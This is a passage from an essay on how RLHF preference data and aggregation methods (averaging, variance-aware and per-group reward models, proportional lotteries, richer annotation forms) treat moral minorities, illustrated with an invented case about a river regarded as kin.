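The table is also based on honest reports. If each group instead reports whatever vector serves it best, the majority can always find a report that places the average exactly on its own true vector. A 20 percent minority can turn the average at most about 14.5 degrees away from the majority's reported vector, and the majority can offset this by leaning the other way. Whenever the two groups' reports settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are almost directly opposed, no pair of fixed reports is stable. Feffer and colleagues argue informally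 that the members of a group would not need to coordinate for this to happen. But the members would need to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average, and an annotator who judges one pair of answers at a time is unlikely to know either.

People can gain from misreporting under the Borda count as well. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30 percent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 45 percent rank them B, A, C, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. A wins with the highest count. If the 45 percent pretend to prefer C to A, their favourite, B, wins instead.

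Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes an individual's incentive to lie. But in this two-group setting the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

### Recording that an answer is in dispute

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model produces an average score and a variance, and the developer fits both to the comparisons. A high variance suggests that something hidden, such as a difference between annotators, affects how people judge the answer. The developer can examine such answers by hand, or train the assistant cautiously by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range.

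They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model did not receive information about which criterion applied. The answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores for one half of the data alone and 77 percent for the other, but only 53 percent for the two halves together, so the method detected the conflict. They also tried prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of these prompts. A version of the new method that scored each answer at the bottom 1 percent of its range did so for 13 percent.

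The conflict in that test was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, so it is uncertain how well the method would detect a moral minority. The method depends on patterns across many answers. A single 90 to 10 split would not be enough, because a small average difference with little variance can produce the same votes as a large difference with a lot of variance.

In the river case, if A and B both have wide ranges, cautious training would favour a third answer that upsets nobody, such as a list of deadlines and forms for the submission. The ten would probably prefer that list to A, but it isn't the help the user asked for.

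### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a more direct form of protection in 2024. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the developer infers several groups from the data, learns a reward function for each, and trains the model to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. With the values given earlier, this method selects answer B, because the least satisfied group gets 0.9 under B and −10 under A.

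The rule does not depend on a group's size. Three people outraged by any mention of the river as kin would have as strong a claim as the ninety if the developer counted the three as a group.

Shirali and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people's choices do not determine the zero point of their scores. Suppose we add 20 to both values for the ten, so that they value A at 10 and B at 21. They would make the same choices as before. But now the ninety are the least satisfied group whichever answer the assistant gives, and the rule selects A, because 1 is more than 0.9. The developer could not tell from the comparisons which set of numbers is right.

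Shirali and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, only a weighted average of the groups' scores avoids this problem. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off therefore needs other evidence of how badly off people are, such as what they say about the harm an answer does.

### A separate reward model for each group

Developers could also stop pooling the groups' judgments. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF). It clusters raters by the answers they preferred and trains a separate reward model on each cluster's comparisons.

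The reward models' overall accuracy in predicting raters' choices rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The two groups that had done worst under a single reward model improved by 28 and 33 points, while the third improved by 7 and became the worst served.

This highly controlled test used 60 simulated raters, in three groups of 20 that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. They made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. The researchers call one group the majority and the others minorities, although all three were the same size. The single reward model was less accurate than chance, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. The researchers used simple reward models and did not train a language model with them. The experiment therefore supports the idea that incompatible preferences interfere with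 each other in a shared reward model, but it provides little evidence about moral minorities.

Clustering people by the answers they prefer is also risky in the river case. The environmental lawyer who chose B for tactical reasons would probably be grouped with an annotator who chose it because the river is her ancestor. Another annotator, who also holds that the river is kin, chose A because they think a machine should not speak about it, and would be grouped with the majority. Even if the clusters were right, the developer would still have to decide which reward model to use for which user, which is a question about personalised models.

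PA-RLHF needs a record of which judgments came from the same rater. Shirali and colleagues show that even a small amount of this information helps. If developers can link each judgment to one other by the same person, they can estimate how much people's scores vary and correct direct preference optimisation for part of the error.

If members of every group judge every pair of answers, a developer can train a model directly on their choices and arrive at the policy with the best average value. But with more than three groups, every training objective that does this has to discard the pairs on which the groups disagree. To use those pairs, the developer has to learn a reward model for each group first and then average them. This takes more work, and the developer again has to decide how to put the groups' feelings on one scale.

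### Answers in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues instead want the model to give an answer about a tenth of the time if it is the first choice of a tenth of the population. They want to do this without knowing who belongs to which group, since developers often don't know this.

Anonymous pairwise votes show how many people put each answer first when there are only two answers, but they may not when there are three or more. Suppose half the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, and B is nobody's first choice. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B, every pair still splits 50 to 50, but B is the first choice of half the annotators. A developer who has only the pooled results cannot tell these two cases apart.

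The results do limit how many people can have B as their first choice. Those people will vote for B in every pair that includes it, so their share of the population cannot exceed B's lowest vote share. Kim and colleagues treat each answer's lowest vote share as a ceiling on its support, and have the model give the answers in proportion to their ceilings. In the river case the ceilings are 90 and 10 percent, so the model gives B in a tenth of conversations. In both versions of the three-way tie, each ceiling is 50 percent, so the model gives each answer in a third of conversations. The half of the population that puts B first would then get two thirds of its fair share.

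No method that uses only this kind of data can do much better, because with M possible answers, none can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share. That limit is two thirds for three answers and one fifth for ten.

Proportional answers are also less popular on average. In a test based on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the film that standard training selected beat a randomly chosen film 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the proportional method's selections. But standard training left some groups with nothing, while the proportional method gave the worst-served group an average of 49 percent of its share. A setting in the proportional method lets the developer choose a point between these two results.

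The gains were smaller in a more realistic test that trained a small language model on preferences simulated by GPT-4.1. When users differed in the style they liked, the worst-served group's share rose from 38 percent under direct preference optimisation to 50 percent. When users differed in expertise, that share rose from 13 to 14 percent. The researchers regard these results as initial evidence, partly because it is hard to measure how often a language model's responses favour each group.

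### One conversation in ten

If one in ten annotators regards a river as a party with its own interests, a proportional model would treat the river that way in one conversation in ten. That probably wouldn't satisfy those annotators or anyone else.

A user from the river's people who values the answers as the ten do has a 90 percent chance of getting A. The lottery is therefore worth −8.9 to her on average, compared with 1 if the model always gave B. Each member of the majority gains only 0.09 from having the lottery instead of B every time, and one conversation in ten still produces the answer that most of them consider worse. If the user asks for several drafts of the same submission, the drafts may also contradict each other about whether the river is a party.

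Giving the minority's answer in some conversations and the majority's in the rest works especially badly for duties, because keeping a promise one time in ten does not partly fulfill it. A model that tells users they owe duties to a river in only a minority of conversations is unreliable whether or not those duties exist. If they do, it omits them in most conversations, and if they don't, it is wrong in the others.

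Proportional representation works better in a parliament than in a lottery, because the minority's members attend every debate and can trade votes on matters they care little about for support on those they care about most. In a lottery, the minority is absent from nine conversations in ten and has nobody to bargain with.

Economists raised similar objections to lotteries long before chatbots existed. In the purest form of lottery, random dictatorship, the organisers draw one person at random and do whatever she prefers. Feffer and colleagues point out that this would fix the problems they found with averaging, because a 20 percent minority would win 20 percent of disputes on average and nobody would gain by lying about their preferences. But they also report that people have rejected it for leaving too much to chance and for ignoring everyone except the person drawn. Richard Zeckhauser thought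 it might be inappropriate for momentous decisions. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues added that someone may trust her colleagues' judgment more than that of a random member of the public, so the procedure could seem unfair to her even if every group gets its share.

These objections are weaker when the stakes are low and the draws are many. If a tenth of users want vegetarian recipes, an assistant that suggests one in a tenth of its replies does little harm and may introduce some people to a dish they like. Users could discover moral outlooks in the same way, since they rarely come across an alternative account of what a river is unless they already know to ask for it. But this mostly benefits people who are curious about the view. Someone who holds it and needs help with a submission would get a reply that reflects it only by chance.

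Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better voting rule alone can reconcile conflicting values, and recommend that groups also have ways to debate them. In the river example, debate might help the ninety and the ten discover that the ninety hardly mind answer B, which the vote of 90 to 10 does not show.

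## What a comparison between two answers cannot record

Suppose a developer has recruited a fair sample, shown everyone an answer like B and found a way of combining votes that neglects nobody. The data could still misrepresent an annotator who holds that the river is her ancestor, because the form of the question leaves no room for much of what she believes. The argument for this rests on four premises about a record that contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one:

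1. The record treats separate individuals as the source of value, so that a thing counts only as far as somebody prefers it.
2. It requires a choice, although a person may have good reason to refuse, or may lack the authority to choose.
3. It puts every consideration on one scale once the developer fits a reward model to it.
4. It keeps the verdict and drops the reasons.

If the premises are true, it makes little difference how many such people vote or how the developer counts their votes. But each premise needs its own defence, and some are much stronger than others.

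### A preference can be about anything

Decision theorists can reply to the first premise that their theory puts no limit on what a person's preferences are about. A person can prefer a world in which people keep their duties to the river, even if she would be poorer and would never see the river again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only how a person's own life goes, from all-things-considered preferences, which take in everything she thinks matters. An annotator who picks answer B for the river's sake expresses an all-things-considered preference.

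Recording what she said as a preference changes its meaning, even though preferences need not be selfish. Suppose a witness tells a court that Smith owes Jones $500, and the clerk writes down that the witness would like Jones to have $500. That may be true, but the court wanted to know whether the debt exists. Similarly, the river's claim enters the reward model as one annotator's wish. A developer could treat her vote as testimony instead. But courts weigh testimony by who was in a position to know, and by Graham's and Watts's accounts, few of the 100 annotators were.

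Duties cause a further difficulty because they bind particular people. Suppose a woman may not draw water without asking the river. If she only wants this rule broken less often, she should break it once whenever that would stop five strangers from breaking it. Few people who recognise a duty think about it that way. Philosophers can avoid this result by defining her preference as a preference not to break the rule herself. But that preference concerns only her own conduct, so it does not show what the rule requires of an AI assistant.

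The best theoretical argument for adding up individuals' preferences anyway is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Applied to AI, it assumes that the system and every person satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utility functions. But the theorem takes the list of parties as given, so it doesn't help decide whether to include a river.

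### The axioms behind a single score

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, one number per outcome can represent them, and she always prefers the option with the higher average number. The axioms are:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
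- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome does not change which she prefers.

A preference can be about anything, whether or not these axioms hold. But turning preferences into a single score that can also guide choices under risk requires all four axioms, and a relational outlook may conflict with completeness or continuity.

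Completeness fails when values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither without finding them equally good, which they call a preferential gap. If she did find them equally good, adding $100 to one would make her prefer it, but with a preferential gap she may still prefer neither.

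Suppose an annotator cannot rank answer A, which might keep her grandchildren in the valley, against answer B, which keeps faith with her ancestor. A third answer, A+, is like A but asks for better compensation. She picks A+ over A 95 percent of the time, but she clicks at random when B is one of the options, so both of those pairs split evenly. No set of scores can reproduce this, because B would need the same score as two answers that are about 3 points apart. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward model ranks B halfway between A and A+, although she could not rank it against either. The model predicts that she will pick A+ over B 66 percent of the time, and B over A equally often.

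Some philosophers think that gaps are irrational because they make a person exploitable. She might swap A+ for B, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for A, which is worse than A+. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following Thornley and Petersen, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. They also cite empirical work finding that people have incomplete preferences. A developer therefore has no good reason to treat a gap as a mistake that more data will average out.

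Continuity fails when a duty has absolute priority. Imagine a man who ranks outcomes by whether people keep their duty to the river, and considers jobs only to break ties. He prefers a kept duty with 100 new jobs to a kept duty with none, and prefers either to a broken duty with 1,000 jobs. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes be as good to him as the middle one. But he prefers the middle outcome to every such gamble, because even a tiny chance of the worst outcome is a chance of breaking the duty.

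A developer can approximate someone who ranks a duty above any number of jobs by using a very large number, for instance a million points for keeping the duty and one point for each job. This reproduces his ranking of guaranteed outcomes as long as fewer than a million jobs are at stake. It fails when outcomes are uncertain, because 100 jobs would then outweigh any chance of a breach below 1 in 10,000, a trade he would refuse. To represent him exactly, the developer needs two scores and a rule that compares the duty score first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe methods of this kind, in which some values matter infinitely more than others or must stay within set limits. Developers can therefore model absolute priorities, but they have to give up continuity and the single score.

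Probably few people need the exact version. Almost every action carries some tiny chance of breaking some duty, so a man who applied his rule literally would hardly ever get to consider jobs. A large finite weight may describe him better than the rule as he states it.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping several scores only postpones the weighing. To act, the system must choose one option, which takes a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision, and he thinks that asking humans every time does not scale. This objection applies to gaps but mostly not to strict priorities, which settle the matter without weights unless two absolute duties conflict. But an assistant drafting a submission is already in conversation with the user and can ask her in one message. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would do roughly this. It would admit that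 some options seem incomparable, help the person understand them and leave the choice to her.

The third premise is therefore true of the usual reward model, but it isn't true of every way of modelling preferences.

### People who refuse to name a price

Environmental economists encountered the second premise long before AI developers did. They often value a wetland that nobody buys or sells by asking people how much they would pay to keep it, or how much they would accept as compensation for losing it. Some people plainly care about the wetland but answer zero, name an impossible sum or leave the question blank. Economists call these protest answers. They usually ask a follow-up question to distinguish them from genuine zeros, then leave them out of the estimate.

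Suppose 800 people offer an average of $20 and another 200 refuse to answer. An economist could treat the refusals in three ways, none of which describes the 200. Leaving them out gives a value of $20 per person, and counting them as zeros gives $16. If even one of the 200 says that no sum would be enough, and the economist takes her literally, there is no average at all.

But protest answers are a poor way to count people with incommensurable values, because many protesters distrust the government with the money or think that whoever damages the wetland should pay for it. Research on protected values, which people say they will not trade for anything, gives a more direct test. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described these values in a 1997 paper. Three years later, Baron and Sarah Leshner reported that people often relaxed them after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was very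 small or unlikely, so some refusals to trade are not final.

Other refusals are firmer. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published a study in which Israeli settlers and Palestinians judged peace deals that gave up something many of them held sacred. Adding money to a deal made people with sacred values angrier, while a symbolic concession from the other side made them less angry. An annotator who reacts like this would think answer A+ worse than answer A, but a reward model that has learned from the ninety that more compensation is better would rank A+ higher.

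People may be willing to choose but lack the authority to do so. In 1998 Wiktor Adamowicz and colleagues questioned whether surveys that ask people what they would pay for something suit Indigenous peoples, partly because some things are sacred and partly because a community may hold its land in common, so that no individual can name a price for it. This problem had arisen in Australia a few years earlier, when a government commission examining a proposed mine at Coronation Hill, beside Kakadu National Park, asked a national sample of Australians what they would pay to protect the area. For Jawoyn people the place belonged to Bula, a creation being whom nobody should disturb. They objected because of what would happen if miners disturbed him, and the survey had no way to record that objection. The government banned the mine in 1991, and the prime minister, Bob Hawke, gave great weight to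 Jawoyn beliefs.

In 2022 the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, published an assessment of how people value nature. It distinguished instrumental values (nature's usefulness), intrinsic values (the value nature has for its own sake) and relational values (the meaning of people's relationships with nature, and with each other through nature). Of the valuation studies it reviewed, 74 percent focused on instrumental values, 20 percent on intrinsic values and 6 percent on relational values. More studies of relational values would help only if researchers also changed the questions they ask. A survey in which people rate their relationship with a river from 1 to 5 includes relational values but still puts them on a scale.

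### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. A person may accept either date, but a reward model that learns from forced choices will favour one of them.

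In a study by Chua and colleagues, three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 of the prompts (79 percent), at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70 percent of cases and rejected all three in only 2 percent. Chua and colleagues argue that a larger or more diverse sample would not by itself preserve this information, because it is lost when the developer reduces several acceptable answers to one winner.

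The 79 percent mainly reflects how tolerant the participants were, so it is weak evidence of whether different cultural outlooks lay behind their judgments. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have shown the same pattern. Their written reasons are better evidence. For example, one answer explained a village proverb as a gentle invitation to join in with local culture, and two of the three participants accepted it although another answer did better.

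In the river case, the result could reverse if the developer asked everyone which answers were acceptable instead of which they preferred. With the values used earlier, the ninety hardly mind answer B, while the ten find answer A abhorrent. All 100 might therefore accept B, while only 90 would accept A, and B would win despite having lost the direct comparison by nine to one. B would still lose if most of the ninety found it absurd.

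### A court puts a figure on spiritual loss

Australia's highest court has put a sum on the loss of relational values, which counts against the view that such values have no place on a common scale. The High Court of Australia's *Northern Territory v Mr A. Griffiths (deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019) concerned Timber Creek, a town of about 230 people. Between 1980 and 1996 the Northern Territory carried out 53 acts there, including land grants and public works, that impaired or ended the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali Peoples over about 127 hectares. Native title is their rights in the land under their own laws and customs, which Australian law recognises. According to the Māori Law Review's *Northern Territory v Mr A. Griffiths (deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), this was the Court's first judgment on how to compensate people for such a loss.

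Three courts in turn set the following amounts, in Australian dollars:

| Court | Economic loss | Interest | Cultural loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | 512,400 | 1,488,261 | 1,300,000 | 3,300,661 |
| Full Federal Court | 416,325 | 1,183,121 | 1,300,000 | 2,899,446 |
| High Court | 320,250 | 910,100 | 1,300,000 | 2,530,350 |

The sum for economic loss fell from 80 to 65 to 50 percent of the land's freehold value because the peoples' rights over the land did not exclude others from using it. The sum for cultural loss stayed at about twice the full freehold value.

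The Human Rights Law Centre's *High Court Recognises Significance of Cultural and Spiritual Loss in Native Title Decision* describes how the judges justified the award. A court first has to understand the people's spiritual relationship with their country, and then "translate the spiritual hurt" into compensation. The joint judgment's test for the second step was what society would rightly regard as an appropriate award. The judges therefore upheld a sum that Australians in general could accept as fair, without claiming to have measured what the loss was worth to the Ngaliwurru and Nungali.

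In its appeal, the Northern Territory argued that the award should have been a consolation for "a loss for which no monetary value can be put", and also that $1.3 million was far too much. The party appealing to incommensurability was the one that had to pay. Making the same point about reward models could backfire, because someone who hears that no number is right may conclude that a small one is acceptable.

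The Commonwealth government objected that the award included compensation for the claimants' sense of having failed in their duty to look after the land, and for the effect on their descendants, but the Court upheld the full sum. The evidence included a painting of Timber Creek by Mr Griffiths (McLeish, 2019, *Compensation awarded in Timber Creek in Australian first*). The judges compared the Territory's acts to holes punched in a single painting, which damage the whole work in a way nobody could measure hole by hole.

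The case shows that a court can put a figure on a relational loss, and that people can ask for one without giving up their outlook. It doesn't show that they would have agreed to the loss for money. Parents may accept damages for the death of a child, but nobody infers that they would have traded the child's life for that sum. Here the loss had already happened, and Australian law generally allows compensation only in money. The award works out at about $10,200 per hectare, but a company that offered the Ngaliwurru and Nungali that rate for the next hectare would have misunderstood the judgment. A reward model's scores are used in just this way, as rates of exchange for choices that nobody has made yet. So the third premise goes too far if it means that no number can ever represent such a loss. The better objection is that a number a court sets for one purpose, after hearing evidence, doesn't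 justify using that number for other trades.

### One verdict, several reasons

Nichols and Nolan (2019) point out that the whole Court agreed on the amounts, although two of the judges reasoned differently. Anyone can read the judges' reasons and use them to predict the next case, whereas preference data usually include only the result.

Spizzirri lists things that one choice between two answers may express, such as a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the system. He claims that no further data about behaviour can resolve the ambiguity, which seems too strong. The environmental lawyer mentioned earlier chose B because some countries recognise rivers as legal persons. A developer could show her the same two answers for a country that does not. She would probably switch to A, while an annotator who chose B because the river is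 her ancestor would probably still choose B. With enough well-chosen pairs and a record of who judged each one, a developer can infer many reasons from choices alone.

But the developer has to suspect both reasons before testing for them. If nobody on the team has thought of the river as a party, they won't design the pair that separates the two annotators. Spizzirri is also right, following David Hume, that no record of what people choose can establish by itself what they ought to choose.

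Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first judges the options by separate concepts, such as honesty or respect, then combines those judgments where she can, and finally decides. A comparison records only the decision, and people who choose the same answer may differ at either of the earlier steps.

A project described by Mushkani shows how much of what people say can be lost, even when a developer starts by consulting them. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped work out what makes a public space inclusive. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops consolidated into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. People then made 37,710 comparisons covering 13,462 images. The researchers turned the comparisons into training pairs by majority vote and used them to train an image generator with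 direct preference optimisation.

In the evaluation, people favoured the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but neutral answers were still common. Mushkani thinks a neutral answer could mean that the image was ambiguous, that its good and bad points balanced out, that it did not show enough, or that people had a disagreement that should not be forced into a choice. Majority voting treats these cases alike.

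The reduction of 634 concepts to six criteria is more striking than the majority vote that followed, but less troubling, because it took place in workshops and used locally defined criteria. It put over a hundred concepts under each criterion on average, so "safety" may have covered both a wish for more police and a wish for fewer. The vote settled disagreements about particular images without identifying what they were about. Mushkani sees a real gain in the model's output, but also a loss in what the process could record.

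### Treating preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have developers keep collecting comparisons, but treat preferences as evidence of values and not as the thing an AI system should satisfy. They point out that annotators seldom report what they personally want, and usually judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They argue that the system should therefore aim at the standard itself. For a general assistant, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. They accept a single learned score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are generally willing to trade one consideration against another.

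If most annotators cannot see why a remark is demeaning, a vote of 90 to 10 that it is harmless is weak evidence. A developer could reasonably give more weight to the people the remark is about, because they are likely to know more about its effects. That could give the ten dissenters more influence without any appeal to fairness between voters.

But the developer needs to know what the votes are evidence of. A standard called "respect" can favour answer A or answer B depending on what the river is, and so can a written principle that uses the word. People therefore have the same dispute again when they negotiate the standard.

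Another proposal is to use the preferences people would have under better conditions. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described in 2004. The system would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted blocking an action to be easier than starting one, and suggested that a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. This seems much better for the 10 percent than a majority vote.

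The result depends heavily on what counts as knowing more. If the system's builders treat hydrology as knowledge and kinship with a river as an error, the idealised annotator no longer believes that the river is her ancestor, and her duty disappears before anyone has counted it. If Watts is right, the ninety are the ones who should be corrected, and being better informed would teach them to hear the river. Somebody has to settle this dispute before the procedure can begin.

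This objection does not apply to every kind of idealisation. Someone who drinks from a poisoned well because she thinks it is clean would want an assistant to act on the facts. People who disagree about whether the well is poisoned can settle the question with a laboratory test they all accept, but people who disagree about whether a river is an ancestor have no such test.

Yudkowsky partly anticipated the problem, because his definition adds that the system should extrapolate our wishes in the way we want them extrapolated. The annotator's own standards would then govern how the system idealises her. But if it does this for everyone, people who begin with different beliefs about what exists may still disagree, or disagree more. Since the system acts only where they agree, it would do nothing about the river. Inaction might suit the ten if the river were not under threat, but it does not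 help them while a company is building a dam.

Faster thinking is also an odd improvement for people who hold, like Coulthard or Graham, that moral knowledge comes from working on the land or reflecting with others. Yudkowsky's idea of growing up further together is closer to their view, though he applied it to humanity as a whole rather than to particular people in a particular place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people sometimes change their values by taking up a new way of life, and that their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. If a woman leaves the valley and stops feeling any duty to the river, extra information does not determine whether an assistant should follow her earlier or later preferences.

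### What a better form could fix

The simplest fix is to give annotators more options. Besides picking one of the two answers, they could choose "both are acceptable", "neither is acceptable", "I cannot rank these", "this is not mine to decide" or "no machine should answer this".

Developers need to record these refusals separately from ties and use them differently. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover ties in the 1960s and 1970s, and their extensions treat a tie as a sign that two scores are close together. Recording a refusal as a tie would therefore turn "I have no right to answer" into "these are equally good". If many people say that a question is for certain elders to answer, for instance, the assistant could tell the user so and say no more.

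Developers can also collect annotators' reasons. Zhang and colleagues have already gathered many written explanations, and language models make it practical to sort them in large numbers. A developer could use them to design new pairs of answers, such as the one that separates the lawyer from the annotator for whom the river is kin. But a model that takes kinship with a river as a figure of speech may put both explanations under "cares about nature", so people who share the annotator's outlook would need to check the sorting.

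A form could also accept judgments from groups. A council might discuss two answers over several weeks and return one judgment, with a note of who took part and who disagreed. This would respect the view that nobody should make moral judgments alone. The developer would then have to decide whether to count the council's judgment as one vote or as the votes of everyone it speaks for.

Other defects would remain however the form was redesigned. If the form had a box that read "the river is a party to this decision", and the annotator ticked it, the developer would still have to decide what the tick does. If it adds weight to B's score, the river's claim is again treated as a measure of how much somebody cares. If the assistant treats the statement as true, it contradicts most of the other annotators. If the assistant reports that some people believe it, it reserves judgment on whether they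 are right, which is what Watts objects to. Collecting more data would not settle the matter, because the developer is deciding what the assistant itself will assert.

Obligations that no vote can cancel raise a similar problem. A developer can make such an obligation a fixed rule outside the score, but somebody has to choose which obligations to treat this way, and the comparisons don't determine which. Refusals also depend on a decision made outside the comparisons. An annotator may tick "no machine should answer this", and the data will include her tick, but it won't stop a machine from answering unless the developer has agreed beforehand that it would.

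## Which minority views should count, and who speaks for a community

Whether a developer should promise in advance to respect a refusal, or to give dissenters more influence than their share of the votes, depends on what claim the dissenters have. Being a minority is not enough to give them a claim, since flat-earthers are a minority just as the river's people in the invented dam case are. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four main grounds for giving a minority influence over something it shares with others: equal respect, the chance that the minority is right, protection from domination, and political rights that a people held before the majority arrived. These grounds support different remedies.

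### Equal respect and the case for majority rule

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes fair procedure as one reason to base an AI system on society's combined views. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, and programmers should not impose their own ethics on everyone else. By this reasoning, each of the ten annotators who chose answer B has the same claim to a say as each of the ninety who chose A, so a developer must count the ten but may still let the majority decide.

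Equal respect is a common argument for majority rule. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with two options, majority rule is the only procedure that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single voter break a tie. A rule under which ten people beat ninety would have to give some voters more power or favour one of the options. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that majority rule gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without giving anyone else's less. These arguments do not depend on the majority being right. A majority can be wrong, whether it is billions of people or nearly everyone in a small valley.

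But the argument from fairness is weaker when the same people always lose. Coyne notes that losers have more reason to accept a majority's decision when they vote on many issues and have other chances to win. If 101 people each vote at random on 20 issues, as if by tossing a coin, each person is on the winning side about 54 percent of the time and has about a one in five million chance of losing all 20 votes. But if ten of them always vote together against the other 91, those ten lose all 20.

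Coyne thinks annotators could have real authority over a system only if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by their judgments. Without those conditions, a 90-to-10 vote among paid workers does not have the authority of an election.

### The chance that the minority is right

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion may be silencing the truth, or part of it. The best-known reply comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785. If each of 101 voters is right 60 percent of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. (If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the figure is about 2 percent.)

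In the river case, it is doubtful that people on either side formed their views independently. The ninety annotators learned at similar schools that a river is a body of water, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ninety separate inquiries would be. The same applies to members of the river's people who grew up with the same origin account.

This ground therefore depends on people's reasons and on how well placed they are to know, and hardly at all on how many they are. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not the Baum cited above) and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation. Roughly, moral aggregation combines values or uncertain judgments, while social aggregation combines the views of different people. A developer who takes seriously a small chance that the river is a party is doing moral aggregation, and would have reason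 to do so even if only one annotator had raised the possibility.

A chance that ignoring a minority view would be catastrophic can justify delaying something irreversible, such as building a dam. But anyone can claim this about their own view, so a developer has to ask what supports the claim before giving it any weight.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, give another reason to protect dissent. They criticise Delphi, a model that other researchers trained on crowd workers' judgments to give a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. Talat and colleagues argue that an average of judgments is no substitute for ethics, because people keep revising their ethics through debate and dissent. They also argue that a model that gives moral verdicts reinforces norms, even if its builders only meant to describe what people think. These arguments support keeping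 minority views available for debate, but they don't establish how often an assistant should adopt them.

### Domination, and rights that do not depend on numbers

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another by having unchecked power over her choices, even if he never uses it. A company that explains a people's beliefs to millions of users, and can change the explanation overnight, has some power of this kind. The natural remedy is a check on the company, such as a right to independent review of complaints.

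Giving small groups extra votes is a clumsier remedy. Baum points out that "one individual, one vote" can lead to a tyranny of the majority, and that the US Constitution protects small states by giving every state two senators. But he also describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it most and picked up obscenities from a vocal minority. A rule that favours small groups would also favour the people who taught Tay obscenities.

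Indigenous peoples have a further claim because they are political communities that governed themselves before the present state existed. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court called tribes "separate sovereigns preexisting the Constitution". Santa Clara Pueblo had about 1,350 members at the time, in a country of more than 220 million people, but its right to govern itself did not depend on its size. The standard of free, prior and informed consent rests largely on this history of self-government, which vegetarians and flat-earthers cannot claim.

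A group's size is an especially poor test of whether its views should count when a state has changed the makeup of the population. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people who want to control a system based on society's values could alter society itself, for instance through fertility policy or genocide. Killing, disease and settlement made many Indigenous peoples minorities in their own homelands, so the descendants of settlers can now outvote them partly as a result of past wrongs.

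Prior rights cover a people's own affairs, such as its land, heritage and membership, but do not give it general authority over what an assistant tells someone in another country about rivers. These rights are also insecure in US law, because the Court held in the same case that Congress can limit or eliminate tribal powers of self-government.

### Standing for rivers, ancestors and future people

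Baum divides the design of a system that follows society's values into three choices: who has standing, how to measure their views and how to combine them. Designers have to make all three before the system can learn from anyone. He compares this with women's suffrage, which women first gained when men voted for it.

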